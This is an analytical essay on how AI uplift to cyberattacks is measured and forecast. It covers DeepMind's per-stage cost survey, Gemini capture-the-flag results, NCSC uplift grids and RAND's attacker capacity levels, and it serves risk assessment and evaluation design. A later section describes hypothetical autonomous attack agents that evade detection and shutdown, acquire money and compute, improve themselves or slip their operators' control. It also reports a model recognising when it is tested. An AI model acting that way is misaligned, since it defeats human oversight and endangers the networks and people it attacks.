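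If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, weaponization must have averaged between 47% and 52% of the total cost in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, compared with 36% overall. Installation averaged 3.20%, but it made up at least 10% of the cost in two of the thirteen attacks.

The 10% threshold is also low, so a stage can count as a bottleneck without limiting how many attacks anyone carries out. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven stages, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would be bottlenecks. The specialists' estimates produced 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks, or between two and three per attack on average.

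The results also depend heavily on one espionage campaign, SolarWinds. Excluding it lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500 and the stage's share from 17.60% to 11.00%, which moves it from the most expensive of the seven stages to one of the cheaper ones.

The survey also can't show whether lateral movement, for example, cost more than exfiltration, because the "actions on objectives" phase covers nearly everything attackers do after compromising the first machine. It has no separate figure for evasion either. Part of that cost falls under weaponization, when attackers make a hostile program hard to recognise.

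A more basic limitation is that the survey assumes a skilled attacker. A median Google expert can do all seven stages, so AI can only save that person time and money. Weaponization, which would cost the expert an estimated $206,700, is impossible for someone who can't write malware. An AI system that does it for them makes possible an attack that otherwise wouldn't happen. Rodriguez and colleagues count the removal of such barriers among the main dangers, but a survey of what attacks would cost a professional can't measure it.

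### Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty tasks

The researchers took 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the private library of the security company Pattern Labs. The tasks were unpublished, so a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Some tasks required finding and exploiting a flaw in a single service or machine. Others required working without alerting detection software, or reaching a goal in a simulated network. Each task had one of four difficulty levels, from "strawman" to "hard", based on the skill an attacker would need, so the evaluation still relies on a kind of skill label.

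The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old. It could run up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both strawman tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The paper's introduction gives the total as 12, including 6 easy tasks and no hard ones, so it is unclear whether the model solved any hard task.

Rodriguez and colleagues also give a success rate for each group of skills, but the text doesn't include the number of tasks in each group. If we assume that each task belongs to only one group and that the percentages are shares of tasks solved, only one set of task counts fits all four percentages and the total of 11 out of 50.

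| Skill group | Success rate | Tasks solved, if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The test has too few tasks to justify reporting success rates to two decimal places. The "11.11%" rate is one success in nine tasks, so a second success would have doubled it. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 16% to 68% for six successes out of 15, and 0.2% to 30% for one out of 16.

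The most surprising result is the 40% score for operational security, the group that includes evasion. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that AI could be a real help with evasion and persistence, and that other evaluations often overlook these phases. They also suggest that the score may be high because these tasks depend less on long sequences of exact commands. On other tasks, the model often failed because it got a command's syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of the same idea. If so, the model found these tasks easier for reasons that have little to do with hiding from a real security team. The conclusion that other evaluations overlook these phases is therefore much better supported than the conclusion that AI could help with them.

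Converting even a precise success rate into a cost reduction takes judgement. For a model that solves 40% of evasion tasks, the saving on evasion could be close to zero if a specialist has to check everything the model does, or well above 40% if failed attempts cost almost nothing and the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. Risk modellers who assign a probability to each step of an attack have to make the same kind of judgement.

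The researchers concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor significantly help with a high-impact one. They expected AI systems of that generation to make attackers faster and more productive without enabling anything fundamentally new.

Defenders would learn less from the same tasks if they were sorted by technical field instead of attack phase. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 48 challenges and grouped the results by fields such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports a score of 65% overall and 80% on web exploitation. These scores show where the model is strong, but not which part of an attack it would make easier.

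### Google's later models

Google has continued to use the 50 tasks. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut, but Google's specialists thought it could probably have solved both tasks without a shortcut. Part of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash may be because the later models could also run Python programs and search the web during testing.

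Google gave a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if even one attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. This rule is sensible for testing whether an ability exists, but it doesn't measure how reliable the ability is, and an attacker's costs depend on reliability.

Google expected the old tasks to become too easy, so it also commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. One might require a model to do reconnaissance, exploit a flaw, explore the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, which is fairly strong evidence given such a lenient rule, although Google called the results preliminary.

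Google used this failure as evidence that the model had not reached its danger threshold for cyberattacks, even though the 11 hard tasks had put it above a lower, early-warning threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the cost argument. If the danger comes from making bottlenecks cheaper, a model that can do the difficult parts is dangerous even if it can't connect them, because a human attacker can connect them.

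Google could answer that the new tasks are more realistic, so a model that fails them may also be unable to do the difficult parts of real attacks. Results for each stage of the 13 attacks would help settle this. A model that fails at the first exploit in every attack would save an attacker much less work than one that completes all but the last step.

Google's 2026 models have come closer to the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still above the early-warning level and below the danger threshold, according to Google's model card, which is quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Google can't rule out that its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, is approaching the threshold without its safeguards. This is the main finding on cyberattacks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He also reports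 that Argon recognises much more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that it is unclear how this affects the results.

According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the security company Wiz had Argon probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, an earlier Google model, at mapping what an attacker could reach, finding flaws and producing evidence that they were real. These abilities belong to reconnaissance and exploitation, the two groups in which Gemini 2.0 Flash had done worst. But improvement over an older model doesn't measure cost, and the test didn't cover what an intruder does after getting in.

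### Old attacks as a guide to new ones

DeepMind's bottlenecks come from attacks between 2010 and 2023, all carried out by people without today's AI. The first problem with using them to predict future attacks is that AI changes the costs. If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90% and left the other costs unchanged, weaponization would shrink to about 5% of the remaining cost, based on the survey's averages, and reconnaissance would become the largest item at 28%. Exploitation would rise above the 10% line without becoming any harder. Rodriguez and colleagues expect such changes and plan to keep updating the basket, but a defender who uses the current bottlenecks to plan a five-year investment may end up protecting the wrong stage.

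Another problem is that all thirteen attacks got far enough to become famous. The survey has no information about attacks that defenders stopped early, so it may underestimate the obstacles that stopped them. If most intruders fail because someone notices them, evasion is a severe bottleneck, even if it took little effort in the few attacks that succeeded.

Repeating a known attack is also easier than inventing it. The specialists read a description of what had worked, while the original attackers may have spent months on approaches that failed. The missing effort is probably greatest in the stages with the most trial and error, such as looking for an unknown flaw.

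Attackers may also avoid an expensive stage. The intruder who wants the architecture firm's tender documents doesn't need an exploit if she can talk the receptionist into giving her a password. She could also pay an unhappy employee, or break into an engineering consultancy with copies of the documents and weaker security. A model that is bad at exploitation but writes persuasive emails could be very useful to her, and a test of only the most obvious route wouldn't show this.

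A bottleneck matters less if attackers can go around it, and most if every route passes through it. A defence against one kind of exploit may only send the attacker elsewhere, but if every route to the documents requires getting them out of somebody's network unnoticed, a defence at that point is hard to avoid. A tester needs a map of all the plausible routes to tell these cases apart.

Irregular, the company that supplied DeepMind's tasks, uses maps of this kind to build the tests described in its working draft *CyScenarioBench*. It studies real incidents, works out what choices the attackers had, and draws them as an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attacker can choose between routes. It then builds new simulated organisations around the trees, with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may fall for a trick.

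The tests have three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence along one branch, and a campaign leaves the model to choose among several routes under uncertainty. Irregular also records how a model fails, for example by taking the wrong branch or losing track of what it has already done to a machine. This could show whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it couldn't combine the skills it had, which AISI often couldn't determine for The Last Ones.

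Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check how realistic they are. It acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real networks and people, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still crude. An attack tree also doesn't include prices, so a model's success along a branch doesn't show whether real attackers would find that branch worth taking.

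### Sorting tests by tactic and by the AI's role

OCCULT, a framework that Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE published in 2025, could provide some of the detail lost in DeepMind's seven stages. It sorts tests by ATT&CK tactic and by the AI's role, such as advising a person or acting by itself. It can therefore give separate results for lateral movement and exfiltration, which DeepMind would combine.

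Recording the AI's role is just as useful, because a single success rate for "lateral movement" doesn't show whether it could help an attacker or replace one.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of research on AI agents, describes OCCULT as lightweight and repeatable, with three benchmarks that simulate real threats. Rodriguez and colleagues note that one of OCCULT's tests consists of multiple-choice questions about offensive tactics. A model can know what credential access is for and still fail to obtain a password on a real network, so a high score on the questions is much better evidence that the model can advise an attacker than that it can carry out an attack. OCCULT's categories also don't include what each tactic costs an attacker. Combining its finer divisions with DeepMind's cost estimates would be more informative than either alone, although the specialists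 would have to estimate costs for about twice as many phases.

### Does every slow step have to get faster?

Lowering the cost of one stage may not lead to more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts from the question of why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. A rate-limiting step could be holding them back. Such a step becomes much harder the more often attackers do it, for example because they run out of companies with weak security. The limit could also come from a reaction to the attacks, such as a police crackdown once the damage becomes too great.

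The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the number of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no strong reaction is holding attacks down, and defenders don't benefit as much as attackers. These conditions are enough for an increase, but the institute leaves open whether an advance that helps with only some of the steps could also cause one.

The stronger claim is true for some attacks and false for others. Attackers limited by their budget can spend the savings from one stage on the others. Using the survey's averages, free weaponization would allow about 56% more attacks for the same money, even if no other stage became cheaper. But if attackers are limited by a fixed supply of something they need, savings elsewhere don't help. For example, thieves whose money launderers can handle only 1,000 thefts a week will not gain much from better malware.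 DeepMind's cost shares therefore fit attackers with a limited budget but are misleading for those who face a fixed limit.

The institute expects little growth in denial-of-service attacks that simply flood a network, because attackers need hijacked machines and profitable, unprotected targets, and AI doesn't add much to the supply of either. It expects more attacks that imitate real visitors to a website, because attackers have to adapt these to each target, which AI can do. For phishing that leads to a takeover of several machines, it lists target selection, writing the messages, privilege escalation, lateral movement and finding the valuable data as bottlenecks, but not initial access. These are the institute's judgements, and it acknowledges that DeepMind's analysis is far more detailed and uses much more data.

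The Golden Gate Institute still makes a good criticism of DeepMind when it says that Rodriguez and colleagues leave out work such as money laundering and don't consider how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Lockheed Martin's chain ends when the attacker reaches the goal inside the network, but a thief still has to turn the stolen data into money. The office intruder already has a buyer for the tender documents. Someone who stole them without one might find selling them the hardest part, and a model with a perfect score in all seven stages might not help with that.

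Defenders can use the same models. Help Net Security reports that Google is giving trusted defenders a version of Argon without its restrictions on cyber work before releasing the model to the public. If defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, successful attacks could become less common even if the cost of finding a flaw falls. Tests of the model alone can't show whether this will happen, because it also depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs.

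## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecast by phase and type of attacker

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which includes a grid forecasting how much AI would help three classes of attacker with five attack phases over the following two years. DeepMind's later heat map doesn't distinguish between types of attacker.

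| Phase | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
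| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale's four levels, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". Plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift", which is easy to misread. In reconnaissance, for example, novices are rated "uplift" and states "moderate uplift", meaning novices would gain more.

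Two of the ratings, "no uplift" and "realistic possibility of uplift", are not on the scale. The first is clear enough, but the second gives the probability of uplift, while the other cells give its size. The NCSC doesn't keep to the scale in its text either. There it expects other capable states, and most of the companies that sell to states, to gain "moderate" uplift in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration, but the grid has the higher rating, "uplift", for two of those three phases.

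### Who gains where

Novices gain most in social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or doing what the attacker wants. AI can write convincing messages without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. An intelligence service with its own linguists probably made few such mistakes before AI.

The NCSC gives all three classes of attacker the same rating for exfiltration. It reasons that AI can summarise data quickly, which helps thieves find the files worth stealing. This is closer to what ATT&CK calls collection than to getting data out of a network unnoticed.

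The ratings for tools are the most uneven. The NCSC thought that AI could generate malware capable of evading current security filters, but only if trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware for this training, but didn't say the same of any other attackers. It rated novices higher here than organised criminals, even though it thought it highly likely that any limited uplift in malware and exploits would go only to attackers who were already capable. The most likely explanation is that novices could buy tools they couldn't make, since the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

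Nobody gains much in lateral movement, which the NCSC expected to go on depending on human expertise.

In the office intrusion, a novice with AI could now write to the receptionist in flawless English, trick her into giving away her password and search her files. But he would be no better at getting from her computer to the server with the tender documents. So the NCSC expected novices to compromise more devices and accounts, but didn't predict that they would take over more networks.

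The forecast has to be split by both phase and type of attacker. A list of phases could put social engineering at the top and lateral movement at the bottom, but it would need a single rating for tools, where organised criminals gain very little and states may gain a lot. A list of attackers wouldn't work either, because their order changes from phase to phase. Novices gain most in only some phases, and they gain more than organised criminals in tools but less in lateral movement.

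The grid has no row for evasion, persistence or command and control. It also doesn't account for differences between targets, although a stolen password is much less useful against a company that requires a second login check.

### Intelligence judgement instead of tests

The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and it doesn't report testing any AI systems to produce the ratings. Using intelligence has an advantage over AISI's and DeepMind's evaluations because it covers what actual attackers do, including in attacks that never become public. But outsiders can't see the evidence or repeat the reasoning.

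The forecast uses the UK intelligence profession's probability yardstick, which assigns a set range of probabilities to each phrase, such as "likely" or "almost certain". Summaries can easily lose this precision. In November 2026 the NCSC called one kind of attack "highly likely", but techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, called it "likely", which is a different term on the yardstick.

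The yardstick also doesn't cover the grid's uplift ratings. The NCSC doesn't define "minimal" or "significant" uplift, so two analysts with the same evidence could reasonably rate the same cell differently. The forecast also explicitly assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as a whole.

### What "from a low base" means

A novice who gets "significant uplift" from AI can still be a weak attacker. Suppose that AI helps a novice's phishing emails fool 5 recipients in 100 instead of 1, and an intelligence service's emails fool 40 in 100 instead of 30. The novice's success rate is now five times as high, while the service's has risen by only a third, but the service's rate is still eight times the novice's.

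The ranking in this example also depends on how one measures the gain. The novice gained more in proportion, but the service gained ten percentage points and the novice gained four. The NCSC doesn't specify which measure it means, though the words "from low base" suggest proportional gain.

Weak attackers can still matter if there are enough of them. If a hundred such novices each sent as many emails as the intelligence service, together they would fool more than twelve times as many people as the service does. The novice column may be the most important one for a firm that wants to know how often somebody will try to trick its receptionist. A defence ministry should probably worry more about the possible improvement in states' tools.

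### The 2025 assessment

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, covers much of the same material in prose instead of a grid, with some large changes.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important effect | Better social engineering | Faster discovery and exploitation of software flaws |
| Kind of change | Improvement of existing methods | Improvement of existing methods |
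| Novices | Gains from a low base, mostly in getting access | Gains from a low base, in gathering information and disrupting systems |
| Lateral movement | Little or no uplift | Not mentioned |
| Evasion | Possible through malware trained on good data | Skilled attackers highly likely to use AI automation to aid it |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Not mentioned | Unlikely to 2027 |

The new emphasis on software flaws moves AI's main effect from the social engineering row of the old grid to the tools row. Part of the NCSC's reasoning is that attackers had already begun to exploit newly announced flaws within days and AI would almost certainly shorten this time further, so organisations slow to install fixes would suffer more attacks. For secret flaws, the NCSC expected the gains to go to skilled attackers who can adapt AI models or build their own. It still thought that only highly capable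 states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

Dropping the grid made the forecast harder to use. The 2025 text names attacker types and attack phases but doesn't pair every type with every phase, so a reader can't tell whether the NCSC changed its view on organised criminals and lateral movement or left the subject out.

The NCSC considered it unlikely that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" by 2027. It expected skilled people to stay involved while they automated parts of the attack chain. The forecast covers only advanced attacks, so an automated attack on a badly defended firm wouldn't contradict it. AI agents have completed whole simulated attacks since April 2026, which makes the forecast look less likely to hold. But nobody was watching for intruders in those simulations, so they aren't a clear counterexample.

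### Forecasts to 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two developments that the NCSC's review forecasts as both highly likely by 2028: China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations, and attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power stations.

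The ransomware forecast combines a phase, a type of attack and a target, so it is more specific than any cell of the 2024 grid. It is also easier to check, since one such attack would confirm it. However, "AI-powered malware" could mean malware written with AI's help or malware that uses an AI model as it runs. Criminals already do the first, so the forecast is modest if that is what it means.

The review puts more weight on speed and scale than on new abilities. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, forecasts that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying the danger is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed old weaknesses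 that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. DeepMind's term for this is throughput uplift, and it fits the 2024 and 2025 view that AI improves existing methods. In December 2026 the agency used stronger language in a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This is compatible with the earlier view, because a large improvement in AI can make familiar attacks much more common.

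### The forecasts and what has happened since

The 2024 forecast covered the two years to January 2026. Each cell of the grid is a claim about how much one type of attacker gains from AI in one phase. Most of the public evidence shows only that someone used AI in that phase, so it can support a whole row much better than a single cell.

The NCSC judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance on their victims. This supports the direction of all three ratings, but it doesn't show that novices gained more than states.

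The evidence for social engineering is a little more specific. The law firm Alston & Bird, in its summary of the NCSC's 2025 annual review, reports that attackers had used AI to generate fully automated spear-phishing campaigns, which send tailored messages to chosen people. This fits the high ratings in this row but doesn't confirm the highest one, for novices, because the summary doesn't include the attackers' skill level.

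The tools row looks too low. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Writing malware was the most common use of AI, at 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560. This is hard to reconcile with "minimal uplift" if many of the accounts belonged to organised criminals. But the figure is stronger evidence of demand than of uplift, because an attacker may ask AI for malware that he could have written himself, or may get malware that doesn't work.

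Nobody outside the intelligence services can check the cell for states in the same row, because states keep their malware collections secret and a "realistic possibility" is compatible with either outcome.

The "no uplift" rating for novices in lateral movement is the easiest to disprove, since one novice who got through a network only because of AI would be enough. The banned accounts used AI across the full range of tactics, including lateral movement, but that doesn't show that any novice got through a network only because of it. The first complete attack on AISI's 32-step range came three months after the forecast period ended, so the low ratings in this row may have been right for the two years they covered and out of date soon afterwards.

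The three equal ratings for exfiltration can't be checked either. By May 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were using AI to process stolen data, but attackers do this on their own machines, where victims can't see how much time it saves.

The novice column is the most likely to gain further evidence, because researchers can recruit novices for an uplift trial, as RAND has done. They can't recruit a foreign intelligence service, so the states' column will probably still depend on intelligence judgement, apart from the occasional attack that becomes public.

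The NCSC also forecast in 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its own incident counts don't show an increase. Incidents that needed the agency's support fell about 21%, from 429 in the 2025 review (Alston & Bird) to 337 in the 2026 review (Constantin). The number of "nationally significant" incidents fell much further, from 204 to 80.

These counts are a poor test, however. They include only incidents that came to the NCSC's attention and needed its help, so they could miss a large increase in small attacks on small firms. They also can't show how many incidents there would have been without AI. The fall from 204 to 80 may not be real. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, Horne said in April 2026, more than halfway through the review's year, that the number of incidents was "fairly steady".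 That is hard to reconcile with a 61% drop over the full year, unless incidents became much rarer that summer or the NCSC changed how it classifies them.

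## RAND's five attacker levels and the AI that works as a whole attacker

Unlike the NCSC's three attacker classes, RAND's scale specifies how many people and how much money each level has. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), defines five levels of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The report is about protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

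| Level | Typical attackers | Staff | Time | Budget for one operation | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority attacks | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The hacker's own |
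| OC3 | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
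| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The intruder at the architecture firm would be at OC2 if she worked alone for a few weeks, used her own servers and spent less than $10,000. The levels describe operations rather than organisations, so a capable criminal group that attacks at random is at OC2 for that attack. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of operations. "State-level" can therefore mean a budget of $10 million or $1 billion.

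A criminal group at OC3 and an intelligence agency at OC4 have the same maximum budget per person, $100,000, and the agency's has to last longer. The agency's advantages are ten times as many people, including some who recruit informants or carry out physical operations, and the backing of a state. The US National Academies likewise describe a major state's attack capability as backed by large resources, national intelligence capabilities and political influence.

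### A scale for choosing defences

Nevo and colleagues built the scale to help AI companies decide how much security they need. They defined five security levels, each strong enough to stop most attacks at the same-numbered operational capacity level. A company that fears criminal syndicates but not intelligence agencies would aim for security level 3.

To work out what each security level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, from exploiting exposed passwords to an armed break-in. The experts helped rate how feasible each method is for attackers at each level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, for example, scores 1 at OC1, 2 at OC2 and 4 at OC3. As a rule, a defence against a method belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that method.

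*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the research ideas behind AI models. These ideas are harder to protect because an employee can reveal them in a conversation.

A defender using this scale starts with an attacker's resources and asks what the attacker could do with them. A tester grading an AI system would have to work backwards from what the system did to the resources. Ten professionals with $1 million can probably find an unknown flaw, but an AI system can find one without having $1 million, servers or a reason to attack anyone.

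The groupings also make more sense for defence than for describing an AI system's abilities. OC3 combines ransomware gangs with disgruntled employees because stopping either requires a similar investment, but their abilities are very different. The employee may have little hacking skill but already has access. Calling an AI system "OC3" doesn't specify which of them it resembles. The scores represent the most capable attacker in each level. This is right for a defender who has to prepare for the worst, but it means the level describes its typical member poorly.

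The boundary between criminals and states is also a problem, because much of what sets states apart on this scale is work that software can't do alone. At least nine of the 38 methods score 1 for OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, although the report's text counts eight. Six of the nine involve people or physical access, such as getting an agent hired by the target, defeating the locks and guards around a building, or military takeover.

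### An AI that runs its own campaigns

A March 2026 paper nevertheless uses the scale to define a future kind of AI system, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The researchers set the minimum at OC3, by which they mean the ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, not the disgruntled employee.

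They chose OC3 for two reasons. Attackers at this level can sustain long campaigns and do serious damage to well-defended targets, as in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. Governments would also have reason to build HACCAs, because operations at this level can serve goals such as spying on important targets or getting into critical infrastructure before a conflict.

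A HACCA needs two sets of abilities. The offensive abilities are those of a skilled intruder, including getting through several machines, staying hidden and keeping access. The operational abilities keep the attacker itself going, and the researchers divide them into five:

- setting up and maintaining the computers, software and network connections on which the agent runs;
- coordinating many copies of the agent, each of which can make its own decisions;
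- obtaining money and computing power;
- avoiding detection and shutdown;
- adapting to new defences and improving its own abilities.

In a human group, much of this is office work, such as renting servers, paying staff and replacing members who leave. Attack phases include a little of it, for example in resource development, but they cover only what one intrusion requires, not what keeps a group operating for a year. The researchers list these functions as abilities, which makes it possible, at least in principle, to test an AI system for them.

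An agent with human support may not need all five. An intelligence service could set up the servers itself and restore the agent after a shutdown, but this would make the attack easier to trace to the service. An agent that operates alone needs all five, whether its operators planned this or lost control of it.

The researchers expect the first HACCA to need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or their equivalent, to run. If the model is very large, only organisations capable of OC4 or OC5 operations may be able to run it at first, even if it attacks only as well as an OC3 group. The researchers expect this barrier to fall quickly, because models that match the best of six to twelve months earlier can often run on a single gaming graphics card. Renting access from an AI company would be cheaper, but the company could cut the agent off as soon as it noticed the attacks.

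### How close current systems are

The researchers judged that no current system could automate a sophisticated attack from start to finish. Models could already do some difficult tasks, such as building exploits, and attackers had used AI for most of the hands-on work in a suspected Chinese espionage campaign. But models still struggled to plan over long periods, keep track of what they had done and recover from mistakes. A specialised scaffold could overcome some of these problems in simulated networks.

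There is less evidence about operational abilities. The researchers cite tests in which agents could rent and start cloud computers when they had an account, but failed every identity check of the kind providers use on new customers. The tests the researchers used to measure progress don't cover long-term secrecy, coordination between agents or changing strategy against an active opponent.

AI progress since March 2026 has weakened part of this assessment. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack, so at least one model could carry out a fairly long plan. But AISI supplied and paid for the computers, and nobody tried to find the model and shut it down, so the result is no evidence that the model has the operational abilities.

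The researchers also compare the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with the length of real intrusions. On average, attackers take about 48 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to another, about 11 hours to make their first attempt to take over the system that controls a network's accounts, and about three days to steal data. The strongest model the researchers consider, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours. It might manage many individual steps of an intrusion, but whole campaigns last months or years. The comparison is rough because the intrusion times include waiting, while the software figure measures hours of work.

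To estimate when a HACCA might be possible, the researchers use two trends to calculate when AI systems will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert a month of work (about 192 hours).

| Type of task | Starting point | Doubling time | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Hacking | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |

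They call the result a suggestive sketch, not a precise forecast. The projected date for hacking may already be too late, because in February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. At that rate, the same calculation gives spring 2028, assuming that task length at 50% success grows as fast as task length at 80% success, which is what AISI measured.

However, a month of work is a low threshold for OC3. If "several months" means three, ten professionals do 30 months of work in total. Copies of an AI system can share that work, so no single copy has to complete a task of that length, but they then need to coordinate, which is one of the untested abilities. A 50% success rate is also too low for steps that allow only one try, such as getting stolen data past active monitoring. GPT-5.2's task length falls from six and a half hours at a 50% success rate to 55 minutes at 80%.

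### Testing the claim that a model is "at the level of a state operator"

RAND places an ordinary state operation at OC4. The table below compares the parts of that tier with what a test of an AI system can show.

| Part of the tier | What a test can show | Who provides it in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Most of it, if the tasks are hard enough | The AI system |
| Staff | Whether many copies can work together | The AI system, if somebody pays to run the copies |
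| Time | Whether it can work for hours or days, but rarely months | Both |
| Secrecy | Whether it avoids detection, if the test has active defenders | Both |
| Money and servers | Whether the AI system could obtain them, but not what an operator already has | Usually the organisation |
| Informants, physical access, legal cover, intercepted communications | Almost nothing | The organisation |
| Choice of targets and willingness to risk exposure | Almost nothing about a future operator | The organisation |

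Most published results belong in the first row. They can support the claim that a model has the technical skill of some of the people a state employs, which is a serious finding, but not that it equals the state's whole operation, because the tests didn't examine most of that operation.

A successful break-in is also ambiguous evidence of skill. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that some targets are so vulnerable that attackers can breach them without a sophisticated operation. A state may use simple methods against such a target, so a model that does the same has not shown that it could carry out the state's harder operations.

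States also don't all belong in one tier. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a market in which attackers can get sophisticated capabilities from commercial, criminal and open sources. The paper divides attackers into "established", "emerging" and "opportunistic". The top tier includes only those with the most advanced, accurate and agile tools, while the middle tier includes both states and criminal organisations. In such a market, a group can have excellent tools without building the organisation needed to produce them, and AI could make this more common.

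### When AI replaces staff and time

A defender of the "state-level" label could reply that the organisation matters less once AI does the work. States need a hundred people partly because people are slow and expensive and need sleep. The HACCA researchers expect one deployment to be able to do the work of hundreds or thousands of human operators, with many copies working at once. If so, a shortage of staff would no longer keep a small group in a low tier.

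The prices support this reply. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code solved a set of security puzzles in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required little knowledge of hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur would cover five such runs. The scale pairs low budgets with weak operations, and that pairing no longer holds for every phase.

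However, the model had no safeguards in that test, and nobody was monitoring the network. The price therefore shows only what the technical work might cost an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model, not the cost of a whole operation.

Extra copies also don't provide everything that extra people do. An OC4 operation draws on several professions, while a hundred copies of one model share the same training and may all fall for the same trap. The copies need computing power, so spending on chips replaces part of the spending on staff. A budget may not limit an agent that can break into networks, because it might steal funds or use other people's computers. The researchers expect criminals to finance HACCAs this way.

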